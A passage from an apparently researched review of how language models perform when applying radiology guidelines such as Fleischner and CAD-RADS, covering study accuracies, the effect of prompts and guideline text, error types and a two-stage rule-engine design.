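Nowak and colleagues told the model to assume low risk when risk factors were missing, unless the nodule itself looked suspicious. The model also had to state this assumption in its answer, which lets a radiologist catch a wrong one. But they also told it not to discuss other scenarios, so if a heavy smoker had a 5 mm nodule and the report didn't mention smoking, the answer would leave out the optional follow-up scan.

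The prompt's handling of the exclusions is more worrying. It listed all four but told the model to ask only for missing information about the nodule, so the model would have no instruction to ask about cancer for the third patient. The required answer format also had no place to state that the guideline didn't apply. A capable model might say so anyway, but the prompt made that harder.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 120 invented nodules

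The most direct test of language models on this guideline used models that are now several generations old. In *Limitations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Applying Fleischner Society Guidelines*, Gamble, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) wrote ten nodule descriptions for each of 12 categories in the guideline. They put each description into the same fictitious report of an otherwise normal chest CT, and asked the models to act as a radiologist and make a specific recommendation under the 2017 guideline.

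GPT-3.5 was right 5.8% of the time and GPT-4 15% of the time. Neither model ever correctly recommended PET/CT or biopsy, which the guideline lists as options for single solid nodules over 8 mm. These nodules are among the most likely to be cancer.

GPT-4's score looks even worse when compared with a program that always answers "no routine follow-up". The guideline's table has 12 combinations of nodule type, number and size, which are probably the 12 categories that Gamble and colleagues used. For two of them, single ground-glass and single part-solid nodules under 6 mm, that answer is correct whatever the patient's risk, so the program would have been right on at least 20 of the 120 descriptions (17%). Strict marking may explain part of GPT-4's poor result, because a model that recommended the correct first scan but left out the second could have received no credit.

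When the researchers added the full guideline to the prompt, accuracy rose to 42% for GPT-3.5 and 66% for GPT-4. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on 600 nodules with the correct recommendations. The fine-tuned model scored 46%, but the four-point difference from GPT-3.5 with the guideline in its prompt could easily be chance.

Gamble and colleagues attribute the errors to both false knowledge and poor reasoning, and the results support this. Supplying the rules raised GPT-4's score by about 50 percentage points, so much of the problem must have been knowledge. But GPT-4 still got a third of the descriptions wrong with the rules, so it also had trouble applying them.

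Radiologists don't always follow the guideline either. In a survey of 834 radiologists, published in 2010, only about 35% to 61% of management decisions for small nodules agreed with the Fleischner advice at the time.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this 120-nodule test with models from 2025 or 2026, so the figures of 15% and 66% shouldn't be used to describe current models. Newer models would probably do much better, given how well GPT-4o applied the full CAD-RADS rules when the prompt included them.

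### Follow-up advice from real reports

The closest thing to a newer test produced far higher scores. *Evaluation of large language models in generating pulmonary nodule follow-up recommendations* (2025), as cited in *GPT-4o for Automated Determination of Follow-up Examinations Based on Radiology Reports* (Kaya, Müller and colleagues, 2026), used 1,009 chest CT reports from one center. GPT-4o-mini gave advice that agreed with guidelines in 92.8% of cases, and Baidu's ERNIE-4.0-Turbo-8K did so in 94.6%. No more than 3.5% of recommendations were harmful.

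Better models probably explain only part of the improvement. Gamble and colleagues gave every category equal weight, including rare ones such as multiple subsolid nodules. Ordinary chest CT reports are likely to include many small solid nodules that need the same simple advice. The two studies may also have marked answers that were close to the guideline differently.

Kaya and colleagues tested GPT-4o on follow-up advice more generally. They took 100 CT and MRI reports from two German hospitals, 25 each for the lung, liver, pancreas, and head and neck, nearly all from patients with cancer or suspected cancer. The model received the medical history, the clinical question and the full report, including the impression, but no guideline text. It had to specify when the patient should return and for what kind of scan. A resident with five years' experience and a board-certified radiologist with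 eight did the same task.

Two senior radiologists then judged the answers against the relevant guidelines without knowing who or what had produced them. They rated the timing as exactly correct, partly correct with no likely harm, or wrong with potential harm.

| Reader | Exactly correct | Partly correct | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57 | 39 | 4 |
| Board-certified radiologist | 59 | 31 | 10 |
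| Resident | 46 | 29 | 25 |

Overall, GPT-4o was about as likely as the board-certified radiologist to give exactly the right follow-up timing. It made 4 potentially harmful errors and the radiologist made 10, but this difference could be due to chance. For the 25 lung reports, GPT-4o's timing was exactly correct in 16 and partly correct in nine. The radiologist's was exactly correct in 14, partly correct in eight and potentially harmful in three.

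AuntMinnie's news article *GPT-4o matches experienced radiologists for follow-up imaging recs* made these results sound better by combining the first two groups. It reported that GPT-4o's timing was correct in 96% of all cases and 100% of lung cases. A reader could reasonably assume that the model named the right interval for every lung patient, but it did so for fewer than two-thirds. The combined figure is still useful because it shows how often the advice was safe.

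The study reports good results for the lung but provides almost no evidence about Fleischner. The judges used the Fleischner guideline as a reference for only three patients, all with lung cancer, and combined it with an American cancer guideline. Fleischner excludes patients with known cancer, so it's an odd choice for them. The judges also used cancer-specific guidelines for most of the other patients.

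The prompt also gave GPT-4o much more information than a findings section would. The medical history could help it choose the right guideline, and it could copy any recommendation for a follow-up scan from the impression. Including this information is closer to how a hospital would use such a tool.

### Extracting nodules and flagging lesions

Before a model can use the table, it has to find the nodule in the report and record its size correctly. João Martins da Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Florida built a tool for this, FiNd, using 21,542 reports, and compared it with seven language models on another 1,016 chest CT reports. Yee describes the results in *Task-specific LLMs more accurate than general ones for identifying ILNs*.

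The language models were 77.7% to 88.6% accurate at identifying incidental nodules. They found nearly all of them, but also flagged many reports that had none. Google's Gemma wrongly flagged about 30% of such reports, and MedGemma, its medical version, about 14%. FiNd was 96.8% accurate at identifying nodules of at least 6 mm and 97.4% accurate for those of at least 8 mm. The language models were scored on a different task, so the gap in accuracy may be smaller than it seems. FiNd's rules were also written for the way radiologists describe nodules, while the language models had only a prompt.

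A perfect score on this test would not guarantee correct Fleischner advice. The researchers used three size groups: under 6 mm or unspecified, 6 to 7.9 mm, and 8 mm or more. A solid nodule of exactly 8 mm falls in their top group, but Fleischner puts it in the middle band, where the advice is a repeat CT instead of a possible biopsy. The first group causes a more serious problem, because software that used it to look up advice could return "no routine follow-up" for a nodule whose size the radiologist didn't state.

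Park, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up*, asked models to decide whether a lesion needed follow-up. They used reports from hospitals in Washington State and included lesions in the lung, liver, kidney and other organs. The lung had the most lesions that needed follow-up. The researchers marked each lesion in the text beforehand, so the models didn't have to find them. In some runs, the prompt also stated which organ each lesion was in.

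The best single model was GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, with an average F1 score of 0.79 on incidental lesions. The F1 score between two human annotators was 0.76. Of the 29 test cases that needed follow-up, GPT-4o missed ten, or seven when the prompt named the organs. GPT-OSS-20b missed six, or five with the organs named.

Some of these misses were due to annotation errors. Park and colleagues reviewed the outputs counted as errors for GPT-OSS-20b with the organs named. In three cases, the model identified the lesion but wrongly classified it as needing no follow-up. In four others, it correctly classified the lesion as not incidental. The annotators had overlooked words such as "stable", which showed that doctors already knew about the lesion. Judging from the published counts, two of these four cases were among the model's five misses.

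In one of the three real misses, the report described a "tiny sub-6 mm lung nodule, follow-up if high risk". The model gave too much weight to the reassuring words and chose "no follow-up", while the reference answer was "follow-up required". Neither label fits the guideline well. For a small solid nodule, Fleischner recommends no routine follow-up for low-risk patients and an optional scan for high-risk patients, so the correct answer depends on the patient's risk level, which the quoted sentence doesn't give. A third label, such as "depends on risk", would have been more accurate.

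The GPT models did have an advantage over two BERT-based models on reports that contained a standard sentence about the Fleischner guideline. Radiology software often inserts such text automatically, sometimes far from the nodule it refers to. The GPT models usually connected the sentence to the right lesion, but it probably confused the BERT-based models, which sort text into categories instead of writing answers and had been trained specifically for this task.

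### When most nodules fall outside the guideline

At some hospitals, whether the Fleischner guideline applies to a nodule matters more than looking up its table accurately. In *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management*, Jöbstl, Luger and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial programs on the chest CT scans of 740 patients in Innsbruck. The programs read images, so the study doesn't test language models. But the researchers also checked whether the guideline applied to each "actionable" nodule, meaning one that a radiologist considered real and not clearly benign.

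The Fleischner guideline applied to only 26% to 28% of the nodules, depending on the program. The main reason was that 516 of the 740 patients had a documented cancer, and doctors had ordered more than half of the scans to see how far a cancer had spread. If a language model had applied the guideline to every nodule, more than 70% of its recommendations would have been for patients the guideline didn't cover. That share would be lower in an emergency department, where fewer patients have cancer.

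A model that reads only the findings section often can't avoid this error. Jöbstl and colleagues had to take relevant medical history from hospital records, and even those were incomplete. The researchers recorded 269 patients as current or former smokers but didn't know the smoking history of the other 471. A hospital could send the model the patient's age, diagnoses and immune status along with the report, but it would still have to treat smoking history as unknown for many patients.

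None of the text-based studies above measured how often a model correctly avoids applying Fleischner. Gamble and colleagues' descriptions all fit categories in the guideline, so a model could have scored 100% without checking the exclusions. A useful test would include patients with cancer, patients under 35 and reports with no history, and would credit models for recognizing each.

The prompt also has to name the guideline, because hospitals use different ones. *Adherence to guidelines for incidental pulmonary nodules* (2025), a survey of Nordic hospitals, found that Fleischner made up 35% of the international guidelines in use and the British Thoracic Society's made up 30%. Three-quarters of the sites combined international and national guidelines.

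The choice of guideline affects which patients are eligible and what follow-up they should have. In Innsbruck, the British guideline applied to every actionable nodule, including those in patients with cancer. For a solid nodule of 6 to 8 mm, it led to a CT at 3 months, compared with 6 to 12 months under Fleischner for a single nodule. Either interval could therefore be a correct answer when a model is asked for "guideline-based follow-up" of a single 7 mm nodule.

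## What instructions, examples and guideline text change

A model that wrongly assigns CAD-RADS 3 to a 55% narrowing of the left main artery may never have learned that this artery has its own threshold, or it may have learned the rule and failed to apply it. The answer is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A hospital can supply a missing rule by adding a sentence to the prompt. If the prompt already contains the rule and the model still chooses category 3, more guideline text probably won't help.

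### Missing knowledge or a misapplied rule

When a model answers incorrectly without being given the rule, researchers can look for the cause by asking the same question again with the rule included. The model was missing the rule if it corrects its answer, and it misread the report or misapplied the rule if it repeats the error. By this test, GPT-4 made both kinds of error with the Fleischner guideline in the study by Gamble and colleagues.

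Either conclusion can be wrong. A prompt with rules or examples usually also shows the model what form the answer should take, and it may include the researchers' own conventions, which no model could have learned in training. Some of the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with the guideline. Remaining errors can also have other causes, such as a report that supports two categories or a wrong reference answer.

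Quizzes test knowledge of the guidelines more directly. In *Evaluating text and visual diagnostic capabilities of large language models* (2025), GPT-4o answered 89% of multiple-choice questions about BI-RADS correctly. Radiology Business' *Are LLMs ready for radiology* describes a test in which five chatbots, including GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, correctly answered about three-quarters of 40 questions based on Lung-RADS and the Fleischner guideline. These models evidently knew much, but not all, of the guidelines' content, though a quiz doesn't test whether they can apply it to a report.

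### A jump from 14% to 98%

*Enhancing the CAD-RADS™ 2.0 Category Assignment Performance of ChatGPT and DeepSeek* (Kaya, 2025) reports one of the largest gains from a better prompt. Kaya modified 100 reports from MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records. ChatGPT o1 and DeepSeek-R1 classified each report with a zero-shot prompt and again with a detailed few-shot prompt based on CAD-RADS 2.0. ChatGPT o1's accuracy rose from 14% to 98%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 8% to 93%.

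The starting scores in Kaya's study are strangely low. DeepSeek-R1 also had no rules or examples in Rong and colleagues' study, yet it chose the right category for 82.6% of the reports. It can't have been ten times worse at grading narrowed arteries in Kaya's study.

The scoring probably explains most of the difference. Kaya compared the models' answers with a radiologist's classification that included both category and modifiers, while Rong and colleagues scored only the category. If the full code had to match, a model that answered "CAD-RADS 3" for a patient coded 3/P2 would have been marked wrong.

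The pattern of correct answers supports this. With the zero-shot prompt, both models were right almost exclusively on category 0, where patients have no plaque and the category alone is usually the full code. Nearly all patients in the higher categories have plaque, but many have no stent, graft or other special feature. The models should have got many of those patients right if the plaque code hadn't counted. Arnold and colleagues found a similar gap between GPT-3.5's scores for the category and for the full code.

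Kaya's result is therefore good evidence that a detailed prompt can get a model to produce the full code. It is poor evidence that the models couldn't grade narrowing without one, because the new prompt may have helped by supplying the plaque thresholds, the order of the modifiers, or simply the instruction to include more than a category. The prompt also eliminated hallucinations, which had occurred in 19% of ChatGPT o1's zero-shot answers and 54% of DeepSeek-R1's.

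The improved answers were also fairly stable. When Kaya submitted 50 reports a second time with the few-shot prompt, the kappa between the two rounds was 0.957 for ChatGPT o1 and 0.873 for DeepSeek-R1.

A fixed answer format doesn't always help. *Structured Prompts Divide Radiology LLM Performance* compared free answers with answers in predefined fields when five models processed 100 requests for CT and MRI scans, a task that includes choosing the right scan protocol. The fields improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, worsened GPT-5-Thinking's and made little difference for the three openly available models. Choosing a protocol is a different task from assigning a category, but the result is a reason not to assume that format accounts for every gain.

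### Ten guidelines, with and without the rules

Bose and colleagues counted invalid answers separately from wrong ones, which better separates format errors from errors in applying the rules. Their benchmark, RXL-RADSet, appeared in January 2026 and contains 1,600 synthetic reports covering ten RADS guidelines, including 100 reports each for CAD-RADS and PI-RADS. It does not cover Bosniak or Fleischner.

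The researchers planned each case around a target category. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then wrote the reports in December 2025, imitating five kinds of radiologist, from a senior resident to an experienced subspecialist. A senior radiologist checked every report for realism, and a subspecialist confirmed the category.

Bose and colleagues gave the reports to GPT-5.2 and to 41 configurations of smaller open models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Some configurations differed only in whether the model's reasoning mode was on. The main test used a guided prompt with the category definitions, the scoring steps, rules for breaking ties, and an instruction to output only the category. GPT-5.2 was right on 81.1% of reports, compared with 61.1% for the open configurations pooled.

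The pooled figure includes some very small models that are unlikely to be chosen for this work. The table groups the open models by number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Model size | Valid outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 billion parameters | 82.9% | 27.0% |
| 1–10 billion | 98.1% | 57.5% |
| 10–29 billion | 99.2% | 73.5% |
| 30–100 billion | 99.2% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.8% | 81.1% |

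Models above 10 billion parameters almost always gave a valid category, so nearly all their errors were wrong choices from the permitted list. Increasing size beyond 30 billion parameters brought no improvement. The best open model, GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters, reached 78.0%, three points below GPT-5.2. The open models ran in a compressed form that may have lowered their scores, while GPT-5.2 ran at full precision.

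These accuracies merge subcategories, so a model that answered 4A for a 4B patient got full credit. When Bose and colleagues required an exact match, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 78.1% and GPT-OSS's to 74.4%. The drop for CAD-RADS can't be large, because only 12 of its 100 reports were in 4A or 4B. But distinguishing 4A from 4B was one of the main problems in the study by Rong and colleagues, and the benchmark's headline accuracy doesn't measure it.

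Reasoning mode seems to help, though probably by less than the averages suggest. The open models averaged 68.4% with reasoning and 56.5% without it, but the tiny models from the Gemma, Granite and SmolLM2 families ran only without reasoning, which lowered the second average. Phi 4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, allows a fairer comparison. The ordinary version scored 71.5%, and a version trained for reasoning scored 72.3%.

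### Complexity affected small models more

Bose and colleagues also tested whether complicated guidelines are harder for models. Two radiologists scored each guideline's complexity from 3 to 10, adding points for its number of categories and modifiers (1 to 3), the number of steps in its decision process (1 to 3), and how much it leaves to interpretation (1 to 4).

| Complexity | Reports | Open models, pooled | GPT-5.2 |
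|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 200 | 73.5% | 91.0% |
| 5–8 | 1,100 | 62.1% | 76.9% |
| Over 8 | 300 | 49.4% | 90.0% |

The open models did worse as complexity increased, even though 98% of their answers on the most complex guidelines were valid. GPT-5.2 did almost as well on the most complex guidelines as on the least complex, and had the most trouble with those in the middle. The complexity score therefore predicts difficulty for small models but not for GPT-5.2.

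GPT-5.2 had no advantage over the pooled open models on two guidelines in the middle group, O-RADS for MRI of the ovaries and NI-RADS for patients treated for head and neck cancer. NI-RADS scores the original tumor site and the lymph nodes separately, but the task allowed only one category per report, so it may not always have been clear which score the models should give.

The prompt comparison used GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 30B (an open model from Alibaba) to classify 500 reports from five of the more complex guidelines, including PI-RADS. The zero-shot prompt was only "Read the report and generate final RADS category based on it". Accuracy was 69.6% with this prompt and 78.5% with the guided prompt.

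Format explains only part of the improvement. The guided prompt produced 1,177 correct answers out of 1,500, 133 more than the zero-shot prompt's 1,044. Only 50 of the zero-shot answers were invalid, so even if the guided prompt corrected all of them, at least 83 of the additional correct answers must have come from reports for which the model had previously chosen a valid but wrong category. Those corrections most likely came from stating the rules.

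The rules could have a larger effect on ordinary reports, because the models may have copied some scores from the impressions of these synthetic reports. Even with the guided prompt, the models got more than a fifth of the reports wrong.

### Errors that remain when the prompt states the rule

Min, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for CAD-RADS 2.0 Extraction*, examined the errors a model makes when it has the rules. Six radiologists from six South Korean hospitals altered real coronary CT reports to create 319 synthetic ones, each in the style of the radiologist's own hospital. The researchers used 100 reports from the main hospital to refine the instructions, another 50 from that hospital for an internal test, and 169 from the other five for an external test.

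Every prompt contained the CAD-RADS rules and required a fixed output format, including the simplest one, which Min and colleagues call "zero-shot" because it had no examples. They then tried adding the sentence "Let's think step by step", three example reports with correct answers, or the same three examples with the reasoning written out. The table shows the share of external reports that each model categorized correctly, excluding two reports with unreadable segments.

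| Model | Rules only | Step-by-step sentence | Three examples | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 94.0% | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4 | 79.6% | 92.2% | 73.7% | 92.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 89.8% | 90.4% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 85.6% |
| o1-mini | 94.6% | 94.6% | 92.2% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-14B | 80.8% | 82.0% | 70.7% | 77.3% |

GPT-4's results are the clearest evidence of misapplied rules. The step-by-step sentence raised its correct answers from 133 to 154 out of 167. That sentence contains no information about coronary arteries, so GPT-4 already had the rules it needed for the additional reports it got right, but wasn't applying them properly. The sentence didn't change the total for o1-mini, which works through intermediate steps without being prompted to.

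Plain examples lowered accuracy for five of the six models. GPT-4o, Gemini and o1-mini each got only two to four fewer reports right, but GPT-4 got 10 fewer and DeepSeek-14B, a small open model, got 17 fewer. This is very different from Kaya's result. Examples seem to add little once a prompt has stated the rules and the format, and a model may follow their details too closely.

When looking up a plaque code from a stated calcium score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned the right code to 70.3% of the external reports with the rules alone and to 94.2% when told to think step by step. The lookup requires only a short table, so the errors probably don't come from missing knowledge.

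The high scores for modifiers are less informative because the external reports contained only 42 modifiers out of a possible 1,014. A program that always answered "absent" would have scored 95.9%. Most models averaged at least 99% with their best prompt, but GPT-4 with the rules alone scored 94.8%, slightly worse than that program.

### What the models got wrong

Min and colleagues classified 113 errors that four models made in assigning the category, even with the rules and worked examples in the prompt. The most common type, with 39 errors, was misinterpreting a descriptive word. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, put a "moderate" narrowing in category 2, although the prompt defined moderate as category 3. DeepSeek-14B made 23 of these errors.

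Another 21 errors involved numbers. In one case, a report described a narrowing of 60% to 70%, and the prompt included a rule for such ranges, which was to take the upper end and subtract one. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly arrived at 69% but then placed it in the 70–99% band. CAD-RADS itself doesn't include the subtraction rule, so a model without this prompt could have had a defensible reason to answer 4A, but Gemini's answer contradicted its own calculation.

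In 23 cases, a model overlooked a criterion given explicitly in the prompt. In one, the report described 50% to 60% narrowing of the left main artery. DeepSeek-14B called this "moderate, not severe" and chose 4A, although the prompt's threshold for 4B in this artery was 50%. In eight more cases, a model miscounted the narrowed arteries. In one, GPT-4 quoted a sentence listing severe narrowing in all three major vessels but applied the rule for one or two.

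So missing knowledge can't fully explain the 4B errors in other studies. In Arnold and colleagues' study, GPT-4o identified 4B well when its prompt included the rules, but the models in the Korean error analysis still missed it, sometimes while quoting the relevant facts.

The researchers attributed 13 errors to ambiguous wording. One report mentioned "probable severe in-stent restenosis or occlusion", meaning that a stent was probably either badly narrowed again or completely blocked. Gemini chose category 5, which is for a blockage, but the reference answer was 4B. An extra rule about arteries would not clarify what the radiologist meant.

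Accuracy also varied by hospital. With worked examples in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 70% of the reports from Incheon Sejong Hospital and DeepSeek-14B on only 30%. At the other four external hospitals, the models' accuracy ranged from about 81% to 100%. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy at Incheon Sejong to its distinctive reporting style. The report they quote from that hospital describes narrowing in phrases such as "moderate to severe", without percentages. A single radiologist wrote all the reports for each hospital, so the difference could reflect one person's habits.

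### Why GPT-4o scored 54% in one study and over 90% in others

GPT-4o chose the correct CAD-RADS category for 53.6% of reports in Rong and colleagues' study, 87% in Silbergleit and colleagues', and 99% in Arnold and colleagues'. In the Korean tests, it scored from 71.4% to 94.0%. The studies differ in their prompts, their reports and the mix of categories.

The mix of categories explains only a little of the difference in scores. Rong and colleagues' category-balanced sample included many reports from the categories where GPT-4o did worst. With the same success rate in each category, GPT-4o would have scored roughly 61% on the mix in the Korean external test. It scored 90.4% there with the rules alone, nearly 30 points more than the mix can explain.

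Rules in the prompt probably account for some of that. GPT-4o's most common upgrade on the Chinese reports was from category 1 to 2, an error that defining "minimal" and "mild" should prevent. Arnold and colleagues included those definitions in the prompt that produced the 99%.

But rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. Silbergleit and colleagues got high scores without giving any rules, though their templated reports and merged categories made the task easier. In the Korean internal test, GPT-4o had the rules and three worked examples but classified only 35 of 49 reports correctly (71.4%). With the same prompt, it reached 94.0% on the external reports. The difference of about 23 points must come from the reports, because the model and instructions didn't change.

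The 54% therefore most likely reflects both the free-text descriptions and a prompt that left the model to recall the rules. Rerunning GPT-4o on the Chinese reports with the definitions added to the prompt would show how much each contributed. Without that test, it would be a mistake to treat 54% as a measure of GPT-4o's ability to apply CAD-RADS, or 99% as the accuracy a hospital should expect.

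### Supplying the guideline document

A user can give the model the guideline itself instead of a summary of its rules. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Reporting and Data Systems Categorization* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in September 2023 with models that are now obsolete. Radiologists wrote 30 reports, ten each for the liver, lung screening and ovarian MRI guidelines, and deliberately made most of them difficult. The researchers started with a bare instruction, then added a worked example, and then a PDF of the guideline. They ran every combination six times.

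Claude-2 chose the right category for an average of 12 reports with the bare instruction, 12 with the example and 21 with the PDF. Wu and colleagues also gave each response a stricter overall mark, failing it if anything in the explanation was wrong. By that measure, Claude-2 scored 4, 8 and 17 respectively. The example improved only the explanations, while the guideline text improved the categories as well. This supports the view that examples mainly teach a model how to present its answer, at least for Claude-2.

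GPT-4 gained much less from the PDF. It averaged 11 correct categories with the bare instruction, 13 with the example and 12 with the document. However, Claude-2 could read the whole PDF, while GPT-4 needed a plug-in to extract relevant passages. If the plug-in missed the right passage, GPT-4's errors would look like reasoning failures even though the model had not been given the rule.

The kinds of error also changed. Without the guideline, the chatbots invented Lung-RADS categories 5 and 6 and used LR-5V, a liver category that a later version had replaced. Claude-2 invented rules 105 times with the bare instruction and 38 times with the PDF, while GPT-4's count fell only from 71 to 57. Even with the right document, the chatbots made simple mistakes, such as putting a 12 mm lung nodule in the 6 to 8 mm range.

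Wu and colleagues found that the chatbots did better on the 2018 liver guideline than on the 2022 lung and ovarian guidelines, and suggest that the models had been trained on more text about the older one. GPT-4's results fit this explanation well. It chose the right category in 104 of 180 attempts on liver reports but only 40 of 180 on lung reports, although Bose and colleagues rate the liver guideline as by far the more complex. Claude-2's results fit less well, since it categorized the ovarian reports most accurately.

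Retrieval still improves results with much newer models. *Retrieval-augmented generation-enhanced large language models for comprehensive CAD-RADS 2.0 categorization* compared standard ChatGPT-5 with a version that could retrieve guideline text, and with Google's NotebookLM. Standard ChatGPT-5 did worst on every part of the classification. The version with retrieval correctly assigned 95.9% of categories, 91.2% of plaque codes, 98.8% of high-risk plaque labels and 95.0% of the other modifiers.

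It got the full code right for 82.8% of the 320 reports. This is close to the product of the four accuracies (82.1%), so the errors seem to be spread across different reports rather than concentrated in a few difficult ones. Although each part of the code looks reliable on its own, a hospital that needs the whole code would have to correct about one report in six.

The two retrieval systems also did almost perfectly on management advice, with a median rating of 3 out of 3. The reports were fully structured, so the study doesn't show how well retrieval works on free text, where fetching the definition of "mild" won't help if the radiologist never described how narrow the artery was.

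### A 2,000-word prompt for models from 2026

Speicher, Demirkol and colleagues (2026) tested five models between January and March 2026, the newest in these prompt comparisons. Their study, *Automated PROMISE V2 Scoring from PSMA PET/CT Reports Using Large Language Models*, used a prostate cancer scoring system different from PI-RADS. PSMA PET/CT uses a radioactive tracer to find prostate cancer throughout the body, and PROMISE V2 turns the results into three codes, for the tumor in the prostate, the nearby lymph nodes and more distant spread. An answer counted as correct only if all three codes matched.

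The models read 126 German reports, including the impression, after the researchers had removed the score. A short prompt of about 250 words outlined the scoring system, while a long one of about 2,000 words gave detailed rules. Both prompts required the same output format, and the researchers reran any answer with invalid or incomplete formatting, which largely rules out format as an explanation for the improvement.

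| Model | Short prompt | Long prompt | Additional correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 86.5% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 73.8% | 81.7% | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.5% | 80.2% | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 78.6% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2% | 74.6% | 3 |

The long prompt clearly supplied something DeepSeek-V3.2 lacked, but that may not have been the official rules, because the prompt also included instructions on how to interpret particular medical phrases and to give the impression more weight than the findings if they conflicted. Speicher and colleagues wrote the long prompt to improve on the short one's results and describe no separate set of reports for developing it, so it may work better on these 126 reports than on new ones.

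GPT-5.4 barely improved. Of its 32 remaining errors, 24 involved the tumor in the prostate, and in 21 of those it chose too low a stage. Speicher and colleagues think these errors occur because radiologists often describe spread into neighboring tissue indirectly.

That would make most of GPT-5.4's errors misreadings of the report, but the study can't confirm it. The experts who set the reference answers looked at the scans as well as the reports. If they saw spread that the report didn't clearly describe, GPT-5.4 could have read the text correctly, followed the 2,000-word instructions and still been marked wrong. This probably didn't happen often, because the researchers excluded 52 of 178 examinations for ambiguous findings or unclear reporting.

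## Separating extraction from rule application

Even with the rules in its prompt, a model can read a report correctly and still choose the wrong category. An alternative is a two-stage design, in which the language model only extracts facts from the report into fixed fields and a second component assigns the category from those fields. If the second component is a rule engine and its rules are written correctly, it will count the narrowed vessels the same way every time and never skip the left main exception.

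### A vessel table and a few lines of rules

Here is another invented report.

> Left main artery: no plaque. Left anterior descending artery: mixed plaque with 75% narrowing in the proximal segment and 40% narrowing in the middle segment. Right coronary artery: calcified plaque with mild narrowing in the proximal segment; distal segment unreadable because of motion.

The language model turns it into a table.

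| Vessel | Plaque | Worst narrowing | Unreadable segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left main | No | 0% | No |
| Left anterior descending | Yes | 75% | No |
| Circumflex | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Right coronary | Yes | "Mild" | Yes |

A short program then assigns the category. This simplified version leaves out stents, grafts and plaque codes:

```
convert words to bands ("mild" = 25-49%)
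worst  = largest narrowing in any vessel
severe = number of major vessels with at least 70% narrowing

if any vessel has a total blockage:          category 5
else if left main >= 50% or severe = 3:      category 4B
else if worst >= 70%:                        category 4A
else if worst >= 50%:                        category 3
else if any segment is unreadable:           category N
else if worst >= 25%:                        category 2
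else if worst >= 1% or there is any plaque:  category 1
else:                                        category 0

if category is 3 or higher and any segment is unreadable: add N
if any vessel is "not mentioned": add a warning
```

The program returns "4A/N, circumflex artery not mentioned". The warning matters because 4A could be too low. If the circumflex artery and the unreadable segment both had severe narrowing, the patient would be in category 4B, and a total blockage in either would put the patient in category 5.

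The model copies the word "mild" into the table, and the program converts it to a percentage band. This would prevent errors like the one Claude 3.5 Sonnet made when it put a "moderate" narrowing in category 2. If the category is wrong, a radiologist can check the table to see whether the model recorded the wrong fact or the program applied the wrong rule.

### How reliably models extract the facts

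The argument for separating extraction from rule application is that it should reduce errors, because models extract facts reliably and the guideline determines the category from those facts.

Current models are very good at extracting single numbers. In *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, Nowroozi, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026) gave four models six tasks of 300 reports each. Three tasks involved finding a number, such as the size of the largest lung nodule, and three involved a judgment, such as whether a bile duct was too wide for the patient's age. GPT-5-mini was at least 99% accurate on every task. Neither GPT-5-mini nor the older o1-mini made any apparent arithmetic errors. The remaining errors included confusing different bile ducts and misreading the notation radiologists use for image numbers.

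Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was much less reliable. When it had to decide whether a PET scan showed any area with a tracer uptake value above 5, in 75 cases it used a value that wasn't in the report. A rule engine would treat an invented value like any other and return a category that looked valid.

The fixed format can also lower measured accuracy. When the prompt required the answer to be only a number in a set format, Llama's accuracy on bone-density scores fell from 98.7% to 37.3%, partly because Nowroozi and colleagues marked any extra text as an error. GPT-5-mini's accuracy stayed at 99.0%. Software can prevent most formatting problems by restricting what the model can output. Puttkammer and colleagues did this in the Munich archive, and every structured report followed its template.

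Filling in a whole template is harder than finding one number. In the Munich study, residents checked 24,638 fields from 920 reports and left 88.7% unchanged, but only 25.6% of CT reports and 7.6% of X-ray reports needed no edits. Some edits may have concerned wording rather than facts, and the model ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so newer systems could do better. Still, the result suggests that a model with 99% accuracy on one measurement may not get an entire report right.

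### Whether the facts determine the category

CAD-RADS suits a rule engine well because the narrowing in each vessel and information about any grafts rarely leave more than one possible category, although a term like "subtotal occlusion" still does. PI-RADS also suits a rule engine if the report gives a score for each sequence. If it doesn't, the model has to infer those scores from the report's description, which is the most difficult part of the task.

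Bosniak needs more interpretation. A program can count septa, but someone has to decide whether "slightly lobulated" means a wall is irregular. A yes-or-no field for irregularity would hide that decision, so it would be safer to store the radiologist's words as well. The programmer would also have to decide what to do with a 3.5 mm septum, which the published classes don't cover. For Fleischner, the program would need a definition of high risk that the guideline doesn't provide, and would have to return several options for some patients.

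A rule engine helps less when the guideline leaves several options open. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, tested one on three sets of treatment decisions, using small open models to read the cases. On a multiple-choice benchmark where more than one answer could remain after the engine applied the rules, it beat the best alternative by less than half a percentage point.

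### Rule engines compared with models alone

The most direct test on radiology reports is *Improving O-RADS Risk Stratification from Ultrasound Reports* (Tan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which used 390 ovarian masses described in Chinese free-text reports from one hospital. O-RADS categorizes these masses by cancer risk, and the test covered categories 2 to 5. Two radiologists set the reference answers from the text, and a third settled disagreements.

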